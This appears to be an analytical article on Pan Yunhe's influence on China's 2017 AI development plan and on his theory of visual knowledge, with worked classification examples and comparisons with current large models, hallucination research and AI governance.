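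The science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission and the CAE then drafted the plan under Vice-Premier Liu Yandong, with several hundred experts taking part. The State Council and the Party's highest body, the Politburo Standing Committee, approved the plan, and the State Council released it on 20 July 2017. Its best-known target is for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

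All five directions survived. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan has a list of eight basic theories, five of which correspond to Pan's directions. ("Swarm" and "crowd" intelligence translate the same Chinese term.)

| Pan's direction, 2016 | Basic theory in the 2017 plan |
|---|---|
| Big-data intelligence | Big data intelligence |
| Internet crowd intelligence | Swarm intelligence |
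| Cross-media intelligence | Cross-media sensing and computing |
| Hybrid-augmented intelligence | Hybrid and enhanced intelligence |
| Autonomous systems | Autonomous coordination and control, and optimised decision-making |
| None | High-level machine learning |
| None | Brain-inspired computing |
| None | Quantum intelligent computing |

The drafters also added much that is not in Pan's paper, including AI chips, national defence, recruitment of foreign talent, and revenue targets that rise to 1 trillion yuan for the core industry by 2030. Chips are the most telling addition, because Pan said little about computing power.

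A smaller possible sign of Pan's influence is the plan's claim of early Chinese strength in "comprehensive reasoning". The Chinese term, *zonghe tuili*, is the one Pan uses for integrated reasoning, but the words are ordinary, so this may be a coincidence.

The Ministry of Science and Technology still organised the national AI megaproject around the same five directions in its 2020 call for proposals, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*. It planned to spend 560 million yuan of central funds on 22 research tasks that year.

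### Pan's share of the credit

The strongest claims about Pan's role come from biographical notes. According to one on Schweitzer Online, he played a pivotal part in drafting the plan and pressed for AI to be included among the state's science megaprojects for 2030. The note advertises a book from his own project, so it is not a neutral source. Li Meng confirmed that AI had been added to the list of fifteen megaprojects as the sixteenth, but he named only one academician at the briefing, Xu, and did not mention Pan.

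Li's description of the technology is better evidence. Asked how the new generation of AI differed from the old, he described a move from knowledge that people enter by hand to learning from big data, from separate media to cross-media cognition, from intelligent machines to collaboration between people and machines, from individual to crowd intelligence, and from humanlike robots to autonomous systems in general. Pan's paper describes the same five changes in nearly the same words. Li also repeated Pan's suggestion that AI might read, manage and recombine human knowledge. Both men may have drawn on a text that the CAE's project team wrote together, but Pan led that team.

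Independent analysts Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, found the plan "clearly driven" by the science ministry, which was losing influence and had an interest in tying AI to its other programmes. They used the term "AI 2.0" for the new technologies but didn't mention Pan. The omission is only weak evidence against his influence, because they were writing within two weeks of the plan's release and focused more on bureaucratic interests than on the origin of ideas.

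The two accounts are compatible. Pan began the study and did more than anyone else on record to shape its research agenda, while Xu's group won over the leadership and the ministries turned the agenda into policy. "Chief architect" fairly describes Pan's part in the five directions but overstates his part in the plan as a whole. Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* dates his appointment as head of the 27-member committee to 15 November 2017. The appointment shows that the ministry valued him, but it came too late to give him any authority over the drafting.

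### The sixty-year forecast

Pan thought machines could surpass people in specialised fields, and in some already had, but he judged this "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years" (before 2076) for general intelligence. He gave no calculation, and his only reason was that human intelligence is biological and differs from artificial intelligence. The forecast helps his case for hybrid systems, since people remain worth including if machines can't match them in every field. Li Meng was less cautious in 2017, when he told reporters that international opinion expected "strong AI", close to human intelligence, by about 2050.

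Pan's sixty-year forecast already looks much too long after only ten years. AlphaGo could only play Go, but today's leading models write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, so Pan's distinction between specialised and general ability has become hard to make.

These models still do some things badly, though, and a defender of Pan could say that general intelligence means matching people at everything. By that definition, his forecast hasn't failed yet, but it would have to hold for another fifty years.

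### Risk in the paper and in the plan

Pan's paper contains very little about risk. In the introduction he reports that "several famous scientists" had warned that AI could end the human race or overtake people within a century, but he cites two news stories, both about Stephen Hawking. He presents the warnings as a sign of public excitement and never answers them. Elsewhere he notes that deep learning models are hard to explain, asks for crowd platforms capable of "safety", and ends by recommending international cooperation on the "appropriate development" of AI.

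Pan doesn't discuss unemployment, privacy, military use, accidents or loss of control. The omission of privacy is striking because his agenda relies on sensors throughout cities and includes "intelligent security" among its applications. He may have left out loss of control because his forecast implies that the danger is sixty years away and can wait, but he doesn't make that argument.

In its plan, quoted here in DigiChina's translation, the State Council went further. It warned of changes in employment, violations of privacy and challenges to law and international norms, and called for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". By 2025, it aimed to have a first set of AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI's security. It also recommended AI for promptly detecting changes in a group's psychology and for "maintaining social stability", without treating either use as a risk.

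## Visual knowledge and Pan's views on large AI models

Pan's AI 2.0 paper concentrated on where an AI system gets its information and gave little attention to the form in which the system should store it. Pan (2019) addressed form in *On visual knowledge*, where he proposed that AI needs visual knowledge, a representation of objects and their structure, movement and relations that a program can manipulate as people manipulate mental images.

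### Concepts, propositions and operations

The basic unit of visual knowledge is the visual concept, such as "cat". It has a prototype (a typical cat) and a range of variation, which sets how far an animal can differ from the prototype and still count as a cat. It also has a structure of parts (a head with ears, a body with legs and a tail) and a set of actions, such as walking and pouncing.

A visual proposition combines concepts, either in a scene (a cat under a table) or in a change (the cat jumps onto the table). Several propositions in sequence make a visual narrative. The sentence "the cat is under the table" doesn't specify whether the cat has room to stand up. A visual proposition would include the heights of the cat and the table, so a program could work out the answer.

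*Visual Knowledge in the Big Model Era* (Wang, Yang and Pan, 2024), a review that appeared in a journal in 2025, later rearranged the theory into concepts, relations, operations and reasoning. The relations may be geometric, temporal, semantic, functional or causal. The operations let a program compose a visual concept from parts or take it apart, replace or combine parts, deform it, move it, compare it with another, destroy it, restore it, and predict what will happen to it. One of the review's illustrations is a car with apples for wheels.

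Pan's pattern programs had done much the same with leaves and arms, and he made the connection himself. Four of the eleven references in his 2019 paper are to his own work, including the 1991 argument about imagery thinking and the 1996 theory of integrated reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also cite the 1996 theory, but as a source on drawing "valid and sound conclusions", which the theory never guaranteed. Their own examples show how hard validity is to achieve. They suggest the rule "If A can cut B, then B is soft", but a diamond can cut glass, which is not soft.

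### The experiments on mental images

The psychology comes mostly from the 1970s. Wang and colleagues cite four experiments, all of which measured how long people took to answer.

| Experimenters | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shepard and Metzler (1971) | Decide whether two drawings show the same block figure or mirror images | Time rose steadily with the angle between the figures, by about a second for every 60 degrees |
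| Shepard and Feng (1972) | Decide whether two marked edges of an unfolded cube would meet | Time rose with the amount of folding needed |
| Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978) | Memorise a map of an island, then move in the mind from one landmark to another | Time rose with the distance |
| Moyer (1973) | Decide which of two named animals is larger | Time fell as the difference in size grew |

The times for rotating, folding and scanning are what one would expect if people carried out the movement in their heads, but they don't show what form the mind uses, for the reason John Anderson gave in 1978. Anderson also wrote the psychology textbook that Pan cites in 2019.

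Moyer's result is weaker support for mental pictures. He and Thomas Landauer had already found the same pattern with digits in 1967, when they showed that people are quicker to say that 9 is larger than 2 than that 6 is larger than 5. People can compare digits without picturing them at different sizes, so the response times for animals may also come from a general sense of magnitude.

Wang and colleagues add that the brain processes images 60,000 times faster than text, and that 90 per cent of the information reaching it is visual. They cite no study for either number. The 60,000 figure has circulated for years in marketing material, and its meaning is unclear because reading is itself a visual task.

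### Classifying a fruit

The idea of a prototype comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found in the 1970s that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A program can use it by measuring an object's features and choosing the category whose prototype is nearest:

y = the category *c* for which d(x, p_c) is smallest

Here x is the object, p_c is the prototype of category *c*, and d is the distance between them. The following numbers, in centimetres, are invented.

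| Category | Width of prototype | Height of prototype | Greatest distance allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Pear | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Watermelon | 25 | 28 | 8 |

A fruit 8 cm wide and 8 cm high is 1 cm from the apple prototype, 2.2 cm from the pear and 26.2 cm from the watermelon, so the program classifies it as an apple. A pineapple 12 cm wide and 25 cm high is 18.4 cm from the apple, 15.8 cm from the pear and 13.3 cm from the watermelon. Because the program must assign every fruit to its nearest prototype, it classifies the pineapple as a watermelon.

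The range of variation prevents this mistake. Because 13.3 cm is more than the 8 cm allowed for a watermelon, the program rejects the pineapple as none of the three. Each category can have its own limit, which is useful because watermelons vary in size more than apples do. But a football 22 cm across is only 6.7 cm from the watermelon prototype, so it still passes as a watermelon. How well a range works depends on the features the program measures, which someone or something has to choose.

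Wang and colleagues present the range as Pan's addition to prototype theory. The idea was not new in engineering, where rules that let a classifier leave an input unclassified go back to the 1950s.

### Recognising a cat by generating one

A program that stores how cats vary can also recognise a cat in a photograph by generating one. It bends the joints of its stored cat, chooses a viewpoint and computes the image a camera would capture. It then compares this image with the photograph, and does the same for its other concepts. Researchers have long called this approach "analysis by synthesis".

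Wang and colleagues give the statistical version, which uses Bayes' rule:

p(cat | image) = p(cat) × p(image | cat) / the sum of the same product over all categories

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dark shape on a sofa must be a cat or a cushion, and that in this house such shapes are cats 20 per cent of the time. The cat model would produce this shape with probability 0.03 and the cushion model with probability 0.01. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 for the cat and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for the cushion, so the chance of a cat is 0.006 / 0.014, or 43 per cent. A sharper photograph then shows something like a tail. If the models would produce this new image with probabilities 0.02 and 0.0005, the chance of a cat rises to 91 per cent.

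The program can justify its answer by showing the curled-up cat that matched. It has to consider many poses, viewpoints and kinds of light, which takes a lot of work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers of this type are harder to train than those that go straight from image to label.

### Multiple knowledge representation

In 2020 Pan proposed multiple knowledge representation, which combines visual knowledge with a knowledge graph and a deep neural network. The knowledge graph holds facts as symbols, such as a cat's place among the species, and a program can search these facts and reason from them. Visual knowledge represents the cat's form, structure and movement. The neural network learns to classify new photographs from pictures of cats and other things.

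Each part can also help the others. A program can reconstruct a three-dimensional cat from photographs taken from several angles, then use it to generate any number of new pictures for training the network. The knowledge graph puts cats, tigers and leopards in one family, so a program could make a tiger by modifying its model of a cat, and would need few photographs of tigers. This works well for cats but would work badly for whales, which look little like their closest living relatives, hippopotamuses.

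Pan compared the graph to human semantic memory, visual knowledge to memory for scenes, and the neural network to perceptual information in short-term memory. The last comparison is poor because a network's weights last as long as anyone keeps the file, which makes them more like long-term memory. Only the passing activity inside the network resembles short-term memory. But the engineering proposal doesn't depend on this comparison. *Multiple knowledge representation for big data artificial intelligence* (Yang, Zhuang and Pan, 2021) developed the proposal into a general framework with case studies.

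### Pan's charges against neural networks

In *Miniaturized five fundamental issues about visual knowledge*, Pan (2021) claimed that visual knowledge can synthesize new images, show how things change in space and time, and display the results. He held that symbols and deep neural networks lacked these abilities.

The paper came out in May 2021, four months after OpenAI showed DALL·E, a neural network that could draw avocado-shaped armchairs. This is close to what Pan defined as integrated reasoning in 1996, though nobody had given the network a store of prototypes or parts. Video models have since learned to show movement. Neural networks that generate images can also be used to recognise them. In 2023 Alexander Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon turned an image generator into a classifier by checking which caption best helped it remove noise from a picture.

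By 2024, Wang and colleagues knew that image generators could replace and combine objects. They suggested only that the generators might struggle with complicated operations, such as taking objects apart or restoring them, and focused on other faults.

They wrote that the billions of parameters in a language model pose an "insurmountable challenge" to anyone trying to dissect it. That claim was too strong even then. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found millions of recognisable features inside one of their models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But finding features does not explain a whole decision, so the basic complaint is still fair.

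Wang and colleagues judged that methods such as chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, were "still far from the true reasoning". This criticism has not held up well. Models that reason at length in words now prove new theorems, and a computer can check the proofs. These models learned to do so without the explicit store of concepts and relations that the review recommends.

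Pan hoped that visual knowledge would let a program learn from a few examples or none. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP did this in a different way. After learning from 400 million captioned pictures, it could sort photographs into categories without any labelled examples of the task, and it matched an older network that had trained on more than a million labelled photographs. So a large model can need very little data for a new task, but only after training on an enormous amount of other data, far more than a child needs.

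Training a network on something new changes its weights, which can make it forget things it learned before. Wang and colleagues propose keeping knowledge outside the model, where people can trace and edit it. This is sensible, and developers already do it by letting models look things up in documents, which don't have to contain visual knowledge in Pan's sense.

Pan's position is strongest on the physical world. At a forum in July 2026, according to 智东西's *WAIC五位首席科学家交锋* (2026), Lin Dahua, chief scientist of the AI company SenseTime, said that nearly all the most advanced models now understand several media as standard. The speakers disagreed about the significance of this. Qiu Xipeng of Fudan University said intelligence still relies on language, while Zhao Deli of Alibaba's research academy expected the next generation of AI to grow from multimodal models. Pan's view is much closer to Zhao's.

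Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, says that video generators are not yet "world models", meaning models that can predict the next state of the physical world. His example, in DoNews's *智源大会最清醒的一句话* (2026), is that they will show pigs flying beside an aeroplane because they learned from films rather than from Newton's laws. This proves less than he suggests, because people can picture flying pigs too, and Pan's theory includes imagined combinations such as apples used as wheels. A better test is whether a model can predict what happens when a coffee cup slides off a table, or recognise that a metal bowl shouldn't go in a microwave. The academy is building tests of this kind.

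He sorts the existing approaches by whether they centre on language, pixels, three-dimensional structure or learned visual representations. The work on three-dimensional structure, such as World Labs' Marble, is closest to visual knowledge. His own academy has chosen to compress text, images and video into a single learned space, which is nearly the opposite of what Pan recommends. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, agrees with Pan that sight is important, and in 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) he puts vision at more than 80 per cent of a world model. But a model can rely heavily on vision without storing prototypes and parts.

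### Can visual knowledge and large models help each other?

Pan criticised Cyc because people had to enter its knowledge by hand, and a large library of visual concepts could have the same problem. The existing substitutes already do. Wang and colleagues note that one successful system for labelling the parts of a scene uses a hierarchy that people defined in advance, and that describing scenes as graphs requires costly human annotation.

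They therefore propose using large models to build visual knowledge. The models would learn visual concepts and simple relations from data, and language models would add what pictures can't show, such as why people built the Great Wall. Visual knowledge would also give the models a store that people can inspect and correct. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that nobody could write the library by hand. But Wang and colleagues also say that the knowledge in large models comes mixed with errors and bias. Someone would have to check the results, which could take as much work as writing the library by hand.

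Part of the theory has some experimental support. The review contains no new experiment but cites two classifiers that members of the same research group helped to build. One, from 2023, replaces the last stage of an image-recognition network with prototypes that it finds during training, so a user can see which examples a new picture resembles. It performed about as well as ordinary networks or slightly better. The other, from 2022, labels each part of a picture and gives every category an average and a spread, which correspond to Pan's prototype and range. It did well on familiar objects and at noticing unfamiliar ones, like the pineapple in the fruit example.

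These gains are real, but they come from a narrow version of the idea. The prototypes are points in a space learned by a neural network, and they don't represent parts or movement, such as a cat's bending legs or moving tail. A user can see that a photograph lies close to a certain cat but not why the network put it there. Capsule networks came closer to Pan's full proposal. Hinton and his colleagues designed them so that each small group of neurons represents a part of an object along with its position and angle. Pan cited two papers on them in 2019, but in 2024 Wang and colleagues called them less practical for real use. The review cites no test in which a large model improved after someone gave it visual knowledge with parts, actions and relations.

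An explicit model is still useful where people need to edit the result. To cut the wood for a chair, a furniture maker needs the lengths and joints, which even a good picture doesn't provide. The case for using visual knowledge in design and manufacturing is therefore stronger than the case for it as a general cure for the faults of large models.

### Specialised models and hallucination

In September 2025 Pan discussed whether industry should rely on general models or build specialised ones. According to a brief summary from the news aggregator GMT8 Press, *Pan Yunhe, former Executive Vice President of the Chinese Academy of Engineering* (2025), he says that specialised large models are becoming more important. He also says that hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false or illogical content, could cause serious problems in engineering and science. He proposes training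 professional models on professional data and on data of textbook quality.

Better data should reduce these errors but can't eliminate them. In the same month, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model would make such errors even if its training data contained none. Some facts appear too rarely for a model to learn them, and most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so training rewards guessing. A chemistry model trained only on error-free textbooks can still guess the boiling point of a compound they don't mention.

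The University of Hong Kong's test of 37 Chinese and American models distinguished hallucinations that contradict the facts from those that depart from the user's material or instructions. 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, in *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, found that the models were generally worse at avoiding factual errors, which textbooks might reduce. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 came first and second. The test covered general and reasoning models but didn't compare them with the specialised models Pan favours.

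China now has several such models. In August 2026 the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics and its partners released a new version of ChemELLM, a model for chemical engineering. Xinhua's *China's chemical engineering large language model upgraded with task execution ability* (2026) gives its accuracy as 81.96 per cent on text questions and 80.75 per cent on questions that include other media, so it still gets nearly one in five wrong. More than 300 companies, universities and institutes have registered to use it, which shows there is demand. But Xinhua gives no score for a general model on the same questions, a comparison needed to support Pan's argument.

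Pan also thinks developers can build general models out of specialised ones. According to GMT8 Press' *Pan Yunhe* (2025), he said this may be more natural than the reverse, because people always become specialists first and generalists later. Once the specialised models were mature, developers would train them in one another's fields until together they formed a general model.

The comparison with people is doubtful. Children learn to see, walk, talk and read long before they learn a trade. Most developers also start with a broad model and then train it further for a particular job. Pan's route has a partial parallel in V3.2, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2025. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then used their output to train one general model. Because the specialists all started as copies of the same general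 base model, the example supports combining specialists but not starting with them.

### Safety and governance

In these papers and remarks Pan treats safety mainly as reliability. He worries that an engineer might act on a false answer, and he, Wang and Yang worry that doctors and the makers of driverless cars can't check how a model reached its decision. The 2024 review links opacity to bias and accountability, and mentions ethical and environmental concerns about the data and computing power that large models use. In each case the recommended solution is a better representation of knowledge. None of this work proposes a law, a standard for testing models or a rule about who is responsible for the damage they cause, and it doesn't address the warnings about loss of control that he reported in 2016.

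His public speaking sometimes had the same emphasis. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2020, he told researchers to follow both the international frontier and the applications China urgently needed, and to work from applications to models and from models to theory. According to People's Daily Online's *聚焦传承与发展* (2020), a separate panel at the same forum, which did not include Pan, discussed the digital divide and the misuse of technology.

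This was partly a division of labour, since Pan's committee advises on strategy. In 2019 the government set up another expert committee for AI governance under Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, which published China's principles for "responsible AI" that June. But Pan's technical proposal has a limit that matters for safety whoever writes the rules. If an opaque network determines which visual concept is used and what happens with the answer, people can inspect the concept and still not know why the system acted.
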